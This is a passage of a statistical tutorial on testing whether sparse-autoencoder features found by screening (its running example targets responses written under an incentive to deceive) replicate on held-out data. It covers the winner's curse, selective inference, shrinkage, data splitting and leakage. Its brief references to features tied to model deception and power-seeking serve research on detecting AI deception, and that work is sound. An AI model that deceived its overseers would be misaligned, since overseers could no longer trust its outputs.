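# Replication checks for sparse-autoencoder feature associations

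## Sparse-autoencoder features and how candidates are chosen

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that represents the internal activations of a larger one as a combination of a few entries from a long learned list. Each entry is called a feature or, in many papers, a latent. Researchers train sparse autoencoders on language models because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated concepts, while a feature often responds to just one, such as Arabic text or the Golden Gate Bridge.

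To find candidate features, researchers collect responses from a language model, label each one (“written under an incentive to deceive”, for instance), and look for features associated with the label. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) picked the two features in each layer whose activations differed most between truthful and deceptive inputs, and described a small set of such features as “deception-associated”. Among thousands of features, some will score well by chance, so researchers usually run a replication check, testing the chosen features again on data they didn't use to choose them. How much this check can show depends on how they searched for the features.

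### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a vector of activations $\mathbf{x}$ for every token. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns that vector into one number per feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the study that took the method to Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet, define the activation of feature $i$ as

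$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i),$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector by adding up learned directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each weighted by its feature's activation:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i .$$

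Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x}) \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert .$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises activation, with a strength set by $\lambda$, so that most features are exactly zero on most tokens. A common alternative, the "TopK" autoencoder, drops the right-hand term and keeps only the $K$ largest activations on each token, setting the rest to zero. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe this version in their primer on the method in *Position*.

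The dictionary size, $F$, is large. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning that they stayed at zero over a sample of ten million tokens. Academic work more often uses smaller dictionaries. For example, *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) uses dictionaries of 16,000 features for Google's Gemma-2-9B and 131,000 for two other open models.

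A feature is a number, and a name like "deception" is an interpretation written by a person, or more often by another language model, after reading the texts on which the number is high. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying, deception and power-seeking, but warned against reading much into their existence alone, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

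Peng and colleagues review some discouraging results for sparse autoencoders, including a comparison on 113 text-classification tasks in which classifiers built on features did no better than classifiers built on the model's raw activations. They argue that sparse autoencoders work poorly for acting on a concept the researcher can already name, but well for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. If they are right, screening thousands of features against a label is where the method is most useful, and errors in the screening matter more than they would in a minor use.

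### One number per response

A feature has an activation on every token, but the label usually belongs to a whole response. The researcher must therefore pool the activations $f_i(\mathbf{x}_1), \dots, f_i(\mathbf{x}_T)$ over the $T$ tokens of response $r$ into a single value $a_i(r)$. Common choices are the mean, the maximum, and a binary indicator of whether the feature fired anywhere in the response.

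Comparing features by their mean activation over a response, their maximum activation, or whether they fired at all can give very different results. A feature that fires with strength 8 on two tokens of a 400-token response and is silent elsewhere has a mean of 0.04 and a maximum of 8. A feature that fires at 0.04 on every token has the same mean but a maximum of 0.04, and both count as having fired. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains that the mean dilutes a signal present on only a few tokens, while the maximum preserves it but is sensitive to outliers. In the paper's tests, which pooled raw model activations rather than autoencoder features, the maximum did best on two tasks and the last token's activation did best on a third.

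Papers differ in how they pool a feature's activations across tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) takes the maximum, partly to make the result less sensitive to length and to repetitions of the same cue. Length still has some effect, because a longer response gives a feature more chances to reach a high value. If deceptive responses run long, many features will look associated with deception for that reason alone. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) uses fired-or-not values by default for classification, but notes that keeping the strongest activations per token could do better in some settings. No pooling rule is best in every setting. A researcher who tries several on the same labels and keeps the best-looking one has widened the search for features, and should count the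 choice of rule as part of that search.

### The running example

The arithmetic throughout uses one hypothetical study, whose autoencoder has 16,384 features. The researchers write 200 prompts and sample 10 responses to each from the language model, which makes 2,000 responses. Half of the prompts give the model an incentive to deceive. The researchers label every response to those prompts 1 and every other response 0. Nobody has judged whether each response is actually deceptive, so a feature that only tracks the wording of the incentive would also correlate with the label.

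The researchers then divide the prompts into two halves of 100, keeping each prompt's ten responses together. Each half has 50 prompts of each kind and 1,000 responses, 500 per label. They use one half, the selection split, to score all 16,384 features, and they keep the 200 with the largest absolute association (about 1.2% of the dictionary) as candidates. They do not use the other half, the held-out split, until the candidate list is final.

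### Association scores

An association is a statistical relation between a feature's pooled activation and the label, and it can be measured with several formulas. The simplest is the difference in means, $\bar a_1 - \bar a_0$, where $\bar a_1$ and $\bar a_0$ are the feature's average pooled activations over the responses with label 1 and label 0. This difference tends to be larger for features with large activations, so Feldman and colleagues first divide each feature's activations by their standard deviation $s$ over all responses (the typical distance of a value from the average), as does the running example.

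Cohen's $d$ uses the spread within the two groups as its yardstick:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_1 - \bar a_0}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2 + (n_0-1)s_0^2}{n_1+n_0-2}},$$

with $n_1, n_0$ the numbers of responses and $s_1, s_0$ the standard deviations in each group. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The correlation between activation and label is $r = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(\bar a_1 - \bar a_0)/s$, where $p$ is the share of responses with label 1. When the labels are evenly split, $r$ is half the standardised difference in means, and it relates to Cohen's $d$ by $r = d/\sqrt{d^2+4}$ (up to a negligible small-sample factor). The standardised difference, $d$ and $r$ therefore rank the features of one dataset in the same order, so reporting that they agree adds very little information.

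AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) works on ranks. It is the chance that a randomly drawn response with label 1 has a higher activation than a randomly drawn response with label 0, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(a_1 > a_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(a_1 = a_0).$$

A value of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 or 0 means perfect separation. For fired-or-not pooling the natural score is the log odds ratio. If the feature fires in a share $q_1$ of the label-1 responses and $q_0$ of the others,

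$$\mathrm{LOR} = \log_2 \frac{q_1/(1-q_1)}{q_0/(1-q_0)} .$$

Researchers often add 0.5 to each of the four underlying counts to avoid dividing by zero when a feature never fires in one group.

Suppose a feature in the selection split fires in 50 of the 500 responses with label 1 and in 10 of the 500 with label 0. Scored on fired-or-not values, it has $d = 0.34$, $r = 0.17$ and an AUROC of 0.54, which suggests a weak association. Its log odds ratio (base 2) is 2.4, so the odds of firing are more than five times higher under the incentive. AUROC stays near 0.5 because the feature is silent in most responses with either label, and a pair of silent responses counts as a tie. The log odds ratio is insensitive to how rarely the feature fires overall. Since sparse features are silent most of the time by design, the choice between AUROC and the log odds ratio largely determines what kind of feature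 reaches the top of the list.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and intervals

Any score computed from 1,000 responses would differ somewhat on another 1,000. The null hypothesis for a feature is that it has no association with the label in the population the responses were drawn from, so any association in the sample is due to chance. A feature for which the null hypothesis is true is called a null feature.

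The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. For a difference in means between independent observations, it is $\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_0^2/n_0}$. For the feature above, the difference in firing rates is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08, and the standard error is about 0.015. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, here from 0.05 to 0.11. If researchers drew many samples and computed an interval from each this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.

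The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of an association at least as large as the one observed. A difference of 5.4 standard errors has a p-value below one in ten million. People often misread this as the probability that the feature is a null feature. The formula also assumes that the 1,000 responses are independent, but ten responses to the same prompt are not. And the p-value has its textbook meaning only if the researcher chose the feature before looking at the data. If the feature was chosen because it had the strongest association among 16,384 features, both the estimate and its apparent significance are biased upwards.

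### Selecting on one split, testing on another

The two-stage procedure is meant to address that last problem. On the selection split, researchers score every feature, rank the features by absolute score and keep the top $K$. They then fix the list, along with the pooling rule, the score and the direction of each association. On the held-out split, they score only those $K$ features and apply a test whose threshold they set beforehand. The running example therefore needs 200 tests in the second stage, instead of 16,384 for the whole dictionary. If the two splits are independent, chance effects that raised a feature's score in the first stage should not carry over to the second.

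"Selection split" is a safer name than the common "training split", which can be confused with the text used to train the autoencoder. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) divides 1,200 text sequences into separate sets, with 60% for training the autoencoder, 20% for scoring features and 20% for evaluating them. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) choose their candidates on 7,063 prompts and compute every later estimate on a separate 1,755.

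Published values of $K$ include 100 (Ma and colleagues) and a range from 16 to 256 (Feldman and colleagues). A longer candidate list is more likely to include a real but modest association, but it also brings more null features into the second stage, where each extra test requires a stricter threshold.

Such a study can lead to three different claims about a feature. The first is that the feature is associated with the label on the selection split, which describes the sample at hand. The second is that the association replicated, meaning that it also passed a rule, fixed in advance and corrected for the number of candidates, on an independent held-out split. The third is that the feature has a causal effect, meaning that the model's output changes when someone intervenes on the feature, for instance by setting it to zero. Guo and colleagues prove that evidence about associations does not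 in general determine the size or even the sign of that change.

### Screening rules in published work

Researchers seldom rely on a single score. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system whose search component, FeatureFinder, compares each feature's activations on one group of prompts with those on all other prompts. It uses a rank-sum test, the significance test that corresponds to AUROC. FeatureFinder keeps a feature if the p-value, adjusted for the number of features tested, is below 0.001, the test score is above 2.0, the log-fold change (the logarithm of the ratio between the groups' activations) is above 0.5, and Cohen's $d$ is above 0.3. The effect-size thresholds exclude trivial differences, which also become statistically significant with enough prompts.

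Even so, many features can pass a strict significance threshold. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando looked for features specific to five language families, the statistical stage returned between 571 and 3,394 candidates per family, and a language model that screened them for specificity and relevance kept between 6 and 30. Passing the threshold is therefore weak evidence that a feature is the one the researcher wanted.

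Liu, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling of Intrinsically Disordered Protein Regions by Reinforcing Sparse Autoencoder Features*, apply a count-based rule to a protein language model whose autoencoder, as it happens, also has 16,384 features. They ask how many of a feature's firings would land in the positive group if firing had nothing to do with group membership. Say that the feature fires in $K_j$ of $M$ sequences altogether, and that $P$ of the $M$ are positive. Under the null hypothesis the number of firings among the positives follows the hypergeometric distribution, the one that governs draws from an urn without replacement, with

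$$\mu_j = \frac{P K_j}{M}, \qquad \sigma_j^2 = \frac{K_j (M-K_j)\, P\, (M-P)}{M^2 (M-1)} .$$

If the feature in the running example were unrelated to the incentive, we would expect 30 of its 60 firings among 1,000 responses to be in the incentive group, with a standard deviation of 3.8. The observed 50 is 5.3 standard deviations above that. Liu and colleagues require a false discovery rate of at most 0.001 (roughly one expected false find per thousand finds), a log odds ratio above 1, and firing in at least 5% of the positive sequences. They then keep the 30 features with the highest log odds ratios. The example feature meets the log odds ratio and firing-rate thresholds, as well as FeatureFinder's threshold for Cohen's $d$.

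Filtering features by how often they fire can change a study's results. Feldman and colleagues discard features that are active in more than 70% of their corpus, which they consider noise. Such a filter would have removed the top-ranked feature in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), which tested features against synthetic copies of themselves on a sentiment task. That feature was active on 74% of inputs. Favoring features that fire often can also cause problems. When *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* ranked features by raw firing frequency, every supposedly interpretable feature at the top had "the" as its leading token. But the leading tokens of its twelve "most selective" features occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few to work with.

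*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* ranks features by enrichment and takes the top 150 for each combination of model and layer, out of between 605 and 1,453 that cleared its threshold. Because this selection guarantees that all 150 clear the threshold, the paper does not report that as a finding.

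## Why the associations of selected features are too large

Ranking features by score can't separate real association from chance, so the features at the top of a candidate list are disproportionately ones that chance has helped. Statisticians call the resulting upward bias in their scores the winner's curse. (The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.)

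### Choosing large estimates means choosing favourable noise

Let $\hat\beta$ be a feature's estimated association, for instance its standardised difference in means, and let $\beta$ be the true value in the population. Dividing both by the standard error gives

$$z = \mu + \varepsilon, \qquad z = \frac{\hat\beta}{\mathrm{se}}, \quad \mu = \frac{\beta}{\mathrm{se}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is sampling noise, close to a standard normal variable in a sample of this size. For a feature that researchers picked before seeing the data, the noise averages zero and $z$ is right on average.

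Now suppose they keep the feature only if $z$ exceeds a cut-off $c$. Over the samples in which they keep it, its average score is

$$E[z \mid z > c] = \frac{\int_c^\infty z\,\varphi(z-\mu)\,dz}{1-\Phi(c-\mu)} = \mu + \frac{\varphi(c-\mu)}{1-\Phi(c-\mu)},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. (For the last step, substitute $u = z - \mu$ and note that $u\varphi(u)$ is the derivative of $-\varphi(u)$.) The added fraction is always positive, so the score of a selected feature is too large on average even when the association is real. The excess is small when $\mu$ lies well above $c$, because the feature then gets in almost regardless of the noise. It is large when $\mu$ lies well below $c$, because only very favourable noise can lift the feature over the cut-off.

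If none of the 16,384 features in the running example were associated with the label, and the features were independent (real ones are not), keeping the 200 with the largest $|z|$ would put the cut-off near $|z| = 2.5$. With $\mu = 0$ and $c = 2.5$, the formula gives an average $|z|$ of about 2.8 among these candidates. About one null feature in 16,384 has $|z|$ above 4, so the largest would be roughly 4. If the 1,000 responses were independent, that would correspond to a Cohen's $d$ of 0.25, above the conventional threshold for a small effect. On the held-out split, each candidate's expected score would be zero.

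Selection also makes the estimates of real associations too large. The table below applies the formula to features of different true strengths, with the same cut-off and a held-out split of equal size.

| True z | Chance of becoming a candidate | Average size of z on the selection split, if selected | Chance of p < 0.05 on the held-out split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.8 | 5% |
| 1 | 7% | 2.9 | 17% |
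| 2 | 31% | 3.1 | 52% |
| 3 | 69% | 3.5 | 85% |
| 4 | 93% | 4.1 | 98% |

The scores in the third column are much closer together than the true values in the first. A candidate with a score of 3 could easily have no true association, a weak one or a fairly strong one.

### What a failed replication means

When the feature with a true $z$ of 2 makes the list, its measured $z$ averages about 3.1, and on the held-out split it falls back to about 2. This is regression to the mean, in which something picked for an extreme first measurement tends to have a less extreme second one. The drop occurs because the favourable noise that helped the feature onto the list doesn't recur, not because the feature has changed between the splits.

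If the 3.1 were accurate, the feature would pass an ordinary 5% test on the held-out split (a score beyond 1.96) about 88% of the time, but it passes only 52% of the time. *The projack*, a paper on ranking bias in large genetic screens, warns that inflated first estimates lead researchers to plan follow-up studies that are too small, and then to declare a real association "not replicated".

Failing the held-out test once is good evidence against a strong association but weak evidence against a modest one. A null feature fails 95% of the time and a feature with a true $z$ of 2 fails 48% of the time, so a failure only doubles the odds that a feature is null rather than modestly associated. A feature with a true $z$ of 4 fails about 2% of the time, so a failure multiplies the odds that a feature is null rather than strongly associated by more than 40. The results for the whole list are more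 informative. If all 200 candidates had a true $z$ of 2, about 103 would pass. If only about 10 pass, which is how many would pass by chance if all 200 were null, few of the candidates can be even modestly associated.

### Why a p-value or a bootstrap interval on the same data does not help

Every candidate in the running example has $|z|$ above 2.5, and therefore an ordinary p-value below 0.013. This would be true even if every feature in the dictionary were null. The relevant comparison is therefore with null features that made the top 200, not with a null feature chosen in advance. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals fail in the same way. If the whole dictionary were null, none of the 200 intervals would contain the true value, zero.

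Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated the simplest version of the problem, in which a researcher picks the largest of several estimates and computes an ordinary 90% interval for it. With no real signal, the interval contained the true value in 0.85% of 2,000 simulated datasets. With a strong signal, it did so in 88.8%, because the candidate with the largest true value nearly always had the largest estimate, so the selection hardly depended on noise.

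A bootstrap interval has the same defect. Researchers compute it by repeatedly resampling their existing responses with replacement and recalculating the association each time. The new samples all come from the same 1,000 responses, so they tend to reproduce the chance variation that inflated the original estimate. For a null feature that scored 3.1, the recalculated scores scatter around 3.1, and the interval runs from about 1.1 to 5.1. Resampling whole prompts instead of single responses correctly widens the interval but leaves it centred on the inflated estimate.

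Stability under resampling is therefore not evidence that an estimate is accurate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example from refugee assignment, using a simulated dataset in which no policy for assigning refugees to cities could beat random placement. A standard policy evaluation method still estimated employment gains of around 60%, and a version with bootstrapping also produced substantial, stable estimates of gains.

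A stricter selection threshold reduces false positives but makes the estimates for the features that pass even more inflated. A cut-off that corrects for 16,384 tests is near $z = 4.7$, and few null features pass it. But a feature with a true $z$ of 2 that happens to pass has an observed $z$ of 5.0 on average.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience and genetics

Neuroscientists call this problem circular analysis, or double dipping. It means using the same data to select something and then to test it, when the test result is not independent of the selection. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), examined all 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57 of them. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, because some distortions are small and a paper's main claim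 may not rest on the distorted result.

Some of these biases are large. In one demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used all their data to pick voxels (small cubes of brain volume) whose activity differed between conditions. They then split the data into training and test halves and built a classifier to tell which task a subject was doing and what kind of object the subject was looking at. It was more than 90% accurate for both. When they ran random numbers through the same procedure, they got equivalent accuracies. When they instead chose the voxels on independent data, accuracy on the random numbers dropped to chance. On the real data, accuracy dropped to chance for the task and to about 75% for the object category. Circular selection had exaggerated a real effect and produced a spurious one, and the first analysis couldn't distinguish them.

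Their second demonstration shows that correcting for multiple tests during selection is not enough to prevent bias. They simulated a region that responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They located the region by searching for places where A exceeded D, using a threshold corrected for multiple tests, and then compared A with B within it. The true difference was zero, but a test at the 5% level was significant in 20 of 100 simulations. This happened because voxels at the region's edge were more likely to be selected when noise raised their response to A.

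Genome-wide association studies resemble feature screening more closely, since they test a million or more genetic variants against a trait and report those that pass a strict threshold. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023) measured the bias by randomly halving data on about 333,000 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and running the same analysis on each half. For body mass index, 71% of the 6,908 variants that were significant in the first half had a smaller estimated effect in the second, as did 80% of the 7,951 variants when the halves were swapped. For type 2 diabetes, where the study had less power, a looser threshold gave more than 5,000 variants per half, and at least 98% of them had a smaller estimated effect in the other half.

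The diabetes data also contain an exception. At the strict threshold, one half gave just 31 significant variants, and 29 of them had larger effects in the other half. This is consistent with the winner's curse because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. The 31 variants amounted to one or two independent signals, and noise happened to lower their estimated effects in the half used to select them. The estimated associations of autoencoder features that fire on the same text would also rise and fall together, so thirty overlapping features that all replicate, or all fail to, provide much less evidence than thirty independent ones.

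### Correcting the estimate without new data

Warnings against using the same data to choose a hypothesis and test it are much older than either literature. Neufeld and colleagues quote one from 1949, and trace the remedy, splitting the sample, at least to a 1975 paper by the statistician David Cox. Splitting leaves less data for each step, so statisticians have looked for corrections that let them use the full sample for both steps and still get valid results.

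Conditional selective inference changes the comparison. Researchers compare a candidate's score with the scores that a null feature would have, given that it passed the cut-off:

$$p_{\text{selective}} = \frac{1-\Phi(|z|)}{1-\Phi(c)} .$$

In the running example, a candidate with a score of 3.1 has an ordinary p-value of 0.002 and a selective p-value of 0.16. A candidate with a score of 4 has a selective p-value of 0.005, which is about the smallest expected among 200 null candidates, so the selective p-values still need a correction for multiple testing. If researchers always keep the top 200 features, the cut-off is the score of the 201st, which depends on the data. They can also condition on that score, as Neufeld and colleagues do with the runner-up when there is a single winner.

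Conditioning works for estimates too. The conditional likelihood of a selected feature is

$$L_c(\mu) = \frac{\varphi(z-\mu)}{\Phi(\mu-c)+\Phi(-\mu-c)},$$

and the value of $\mu$ that maximises it is the corrected score. For an observed 3.1 this is about 2, so the correction amounts to reading the table above from right to left. For an observed 2.6 it is about 0.5. For an observed 4 it is 3.8, hardly a correction at all, although 4 is what the luckiest feature in an all-null dictionary would score. The method treats each feature on its own and takes no account of how many others were competing.

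In genetic data, Forde and colleagues found that conditional-likelihood estimates often had larger errors than uncorrected ones, mainly because they shrank effects near the selection threshold too much. In five of six UK Biobank comparisons, at least one of the three versions they tried was worse than no correction.

The intervals can also become too wide to be useful when a score is close to the cut-off, because such a score gives little information beyond the fact that the feature was selected. If a candidate scores 2.6 against a cut-off of 2.5, a 95% conditional interval for $\mu$ runs from about −0.6 to 3.6. Conditioning on the direction of the association as well widens the interval to about −34 to 3.6.

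Is it worth paying that much? Neufeld and colleagues argue that it is, because weaker guarantees can hide the failures that matter most. They simulated a contest between one real effect, with a true $z$ of 4, and a set of null candidates, and widened the 90% intervals to allow for all of them. Overall, the interval for the winner contained the truth 98% of the time. In the datasets where a null candidate won, it did so only 81% of the time. Researchers using such intervals would be overconfident exactly when they had picked the wrong candidate. Neufeld and colleagues concede, though, that a conditional guarantee sometimes leaves almost no power, and that a more modest one may then be more realistic. (False-coverage-rate intervals, which limit the expected share of misses among the intervals a study reports, are one such compromise.)

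All conditional methods require a selection rule that researchers can write down exactly. If someone removes features from the list because their top texts look uninteresting, the formula no longer applies. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) presents software that saves some of the work by deriving the selection condition from the researcher's own code, including code that keeps the features most correlated with an outcome. The method still assumes that the noise in the outcome is normally distributed with a known covariance. A 0/1 label is not normally distributed, so for feature screening its guarantee would be approximate at best.

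### Shrinkage and data thinning

Empirical-Bayes shrinkage uses the features that did *not* make the list. Let $p(z)$ be the density of observed scores across the whole dictionary. Tweedie's formula gives the average true score of features with observed score $z$:

$$E[\mu \mid z] = z + \frac{d}{dz}\log p(z) .$$

If every feature is null, $p$ is the standard normal density, the added term is $-z$, and the estimate is zero whatever the observed score. If instead 1% of features have a true $z$ of 4 and the rest are null, an observed score of 3 shrinks to 1.4, because most features with that score are null and scored high by chance. An observed score of 5 shrinks only to 4.0. The estimate doesn't require knowing these proportions beforehand, because the density of scores already reflects them.

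With the true $p(z)$, no other estimator has a smaller average squared error over all the features. But researchers have to estimate $p(z)$, and the estimate is least accurate in the tails, where the candidate features are. This is because a dictionary of 16,384 features has many scores near zero and very few near 4.

Forde and colleagues proposed a bootstrap that, unlike the one described earlier, repeats the ranking. They draw a new score for every variant around its observed score, rank the new scores, and compare the new score at each rank with the original score of the same variant. The difference, smoothed over ranks, estimates the bias. On the body-mass and height data, the correction reduced the estimated squared error of the significant effects by about 40%. In an all-null dictionary, it would remove only part of the bias, lowering the top score from about 4 to about 1.2 when the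 true value is zero. Forde and colleagues also suggest that shrinkage methods of this kind need at least 30 independent significant signals to be reliable, and a screen for one behaviour may well have fewer.

Data thinning splits each score instead of splitting the responses. For a chosen fraction $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, the researcher draws artificial noise $\zeta$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$, and computes

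$$z^{\text{sel}} = \epsilon z + \zeta, \qquad z^{\text{inf}} = z - z^{\text{sel}} .$$

If $z$ is normal with variance 1, the two parts are independent, with means $\epsilon\mu$ and $(1-\epsilon)\mu$. The researcher ranks features by $z^{\text{sel}}$ and tests the chosen ones on $z^{\text{inf}}$. This works even when the researcher has only one summary score per feature and no responses to divide.

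The two parts are independent only if $z$ has variance 1. If its true variance is $v$, their covariance is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)(v-1)$. Treating ten responses to one prompt as independent when computing standard errors usually makes $v$ greater than 1. The two parts then share noise, so some of the noise that helped a feature get selected also inflates its association in the test. Shrinkage and conditional likelihood use the same normal model with variance 1, so they treat some of the extra noise as signal. If features are correlated, the artificial noise must also have the same correlations as the real noise.

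### What splitting costs

Researchers who split the data by observation don't have to model how they selected candidates. They can choose candidates by any rule, including by eye, and an ordinary test on independent held-out data remains valid. However, as Katsuoka and colleagues point out, splitting reduces the power of both the selection and the test, because each uses only part of the data.

A feature's true $z$ grows with the square root of the sample size, so a feature with a true $z$ of 2 in each half of the running example has a true $z$ of 2.8 in all 2,000 responses. It would make the top 200 about 63% of the time with the full data and 31% with half. If researchers had named it in advance and tested it once, it would have passed about 81% of the time with the full data and 52% with half. When the data are split, the feature has to be selected in one half and then pass the test in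 the other, which has a 16% chance of happening before any correction for the other 199 tests.

Changing the proportions of the split does not help much. With 80% of the responses used for selection and 20% for testing, this feature becomes a candidate 51% of the time but passes the held-out test only 24% of the time, and the chance of both falls to 12%. A roughly even split is close to the best for a feature of this strength.

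Cox's own assessment was more favourable: according to Vovk, in *Data splitting with e-values*, Cox analysed an idealised example and found that splitting was about 80% efficient. Vovk's more serious objection is that the split is random, so two people with the same data can get very different answers. He proposes replacing p-values with e-values, which are non-negative statistics whose average under the null hypothesis is at most 1. The average of e-values over many random splits is also an e-value, so the result need not depend on a single split.

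Data carving can recover some of the lost power by using the information left in the selection split, beyond which features were selected, in the final test. Neufeld and colleagues report that it is strictly more powerful than splitting, but the calculations are hard and ready-made software is scarce. Screening a dictionary often mixes several thresholds with human judgement, so splitting is usually more practical, and collecting more prompts is a better use of effort.

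Splitting the data removes only the chance error that differs between the halves. A difference in response length between the labels, for instance, survives because it is present in both halves. Bastani and colleagues make this point for policy evaluation, where splitting corrects the winner's curse only if the underlying estimates are unbiased. The halves must also be independent. In experiments by Katsuoka and colleagues, which put alternate observations into each half, the held-out test kept its 5% error rate when observations were independent. It did not when neighbouring observations were correlated, because each observation's neighbours were in the other half.

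## How selected features can look replicated on held-out data

A held-out test protects against the winner's curse only if null features rarely pass it and the held-out responses are independent of the ones used for selection. A study can fail either condition without the results showing it. Half of all null features pass under a loose rule. If the split is poor, the chance patterns that got a feature selected appear again in the held-out data.

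### Replication rules and what chance produces

"Replicated" can mean several things. The loosest rule requires only that the association have the same sign on both splits. A stricter rule requires the held-out 95% confidence interval to exclude zero in the direction seen on the selection split. An even stricter rule requires the held-out p-value to remain significant after correction for the number of candidates. Other rules compare effect sizes, requiring that the held-out estimate not differ significantly from the selection-split estimate, or that it be at least half as large.

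Suppose that all 200 candidates in the running example are null features and that the two splits are independent. A null feature's held-out score is equally likely to be positive or negative, so about 100 candidates keep their sign. Its 95% interval excludes zero 5% of the time, and half of those exclusions are in the selected direction, so about 5 candidates pass a rule that requires one. Counting exclusions in either direction would give about 10, half of which contradict the original finding. The table adds the other rules and the chance that a candidate with a real association passes each rule.

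| Rule | Null candidates passing, out of 200 | Chance of passing if true z is 2 | Chance of passing if true z is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign | 100 | 98% | nearly 100% |
| Held-out estimate not significantly different from the first | 96 | 92% | 96% |
| Held-out estimate at least half the first, same sign | 16 | 66% | 96% |
| 95% interval excludes zero, same direction | 5 | 52% | 98% |
| p below 0.05/200, same direction | 0.03 | 5% | 63% |

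Agreement in size, the test in the second row, is less demanding than it sounds. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of $\sqrt 2$, so it has to exceed 2.8 to be significant. A candidate that scored 2.7 on the selection split and zero on the held-out split would count as compatible.

Requiring the held-out effect to be at least half the original size excludes more null features, but it also rejects a third of the features with a true $z$ of 2, because the winner's curse has inflated the original estimates. A minimum effect size fixed in advance, such as a Cohen's $d$ of 0.2, makes more sense.

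The last row shows that most modest associations fail the strict corrected threshold. This threshold also brings back the winner's curse, because features with a true $z$ of 2 that pass it have an average held-out score of about 4.1. Researchers should therefore report the held-out estimates for all 200 candidates, including those that failed.

Sign agreement is still useful as a summary of the whole list. If 140 of the 200 candidates keep their sign, roughly 80 are probably not null, because nearly all of those 80 would keep it and so would half of the other 120. The count doesn't show which 80. It is also less precise when features are correlated. If all 200 candidates were null and independent, the count would vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 7. If they instead formed 20 groups of ten that rise and fall together, the standard deviation would be 22, and 130 agreements would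 be unremarkable.

Published work uses both kinds of rule. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* counts a feature as supported if its standardised difference on the evaluation data exceeds 1.96 in the expected direction. Up to about 4 of every 150 null features would pass such a rule by chance, so a few supported features in a group of 150 would be weak evidence of replication.

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) shows why the baseline for agreement in direction need not be 50%. Mei and Ma looked for features whose activations change consistently when someone adds irrelevant text to a prompt, reformats it or rewords it. They chose the features and their directions using some variants, then checked whether those directions held on other variants. The selected features moved in the chosen direction 95.2% of the time, but features drawn at random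 from the same candidate pool did so 75.8% of the time. The held-out variants altered the same base prompts in similar ways, so it isn't surprising that an arbitrary feature usually repeated its direction. The evidence for the selection method is therefore the gap between 95.2% and 75.8%.

### Leakage between the splits

In the running example, the researchers keep each prompt's ten responses in the same half of the data. Suppose they had instead shuffled all 2,000 responses and split them into two halves of 1,000. Nearly every prompt would then have about five responses in each half, even though no single response would be in both.

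A feature that fires on text about sailing may have nothing to do with incentives to deceive. But if four of the 100 incentive prompts happen to mention boats and none of the other prompts do, the feature will score well on the selection split. It will also score well on the held-out split, because that split contains responses to the same four prompts. This is an example of leakage, in which the two splits share information that lets a chance pattern reappear.

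To see how large the effect is, let $\rho$ be the correlation between a null feature's activations on two responses to the same prompt. Scale the activations to have variance 1 and write the activation on response $i$ to prompt $p$ as

$$a_{pi} = u_p + e_{pi}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(u_p) = \rho, \quad \mathrm{Var}(e_{pi}) = 1-\rho .$$

The prompt effect $u_p$ is common to all ten responses and $e_{pi}$ is particular to one of them. If $m$ of a prompt's responses are in each split, their average in one split has variance $\rho + (1-\rho)/m$. The averages in the two splits have covariance $\rho$, since both contain $u_p$. Their correlation is therefore

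$$r = \frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/m} .$$

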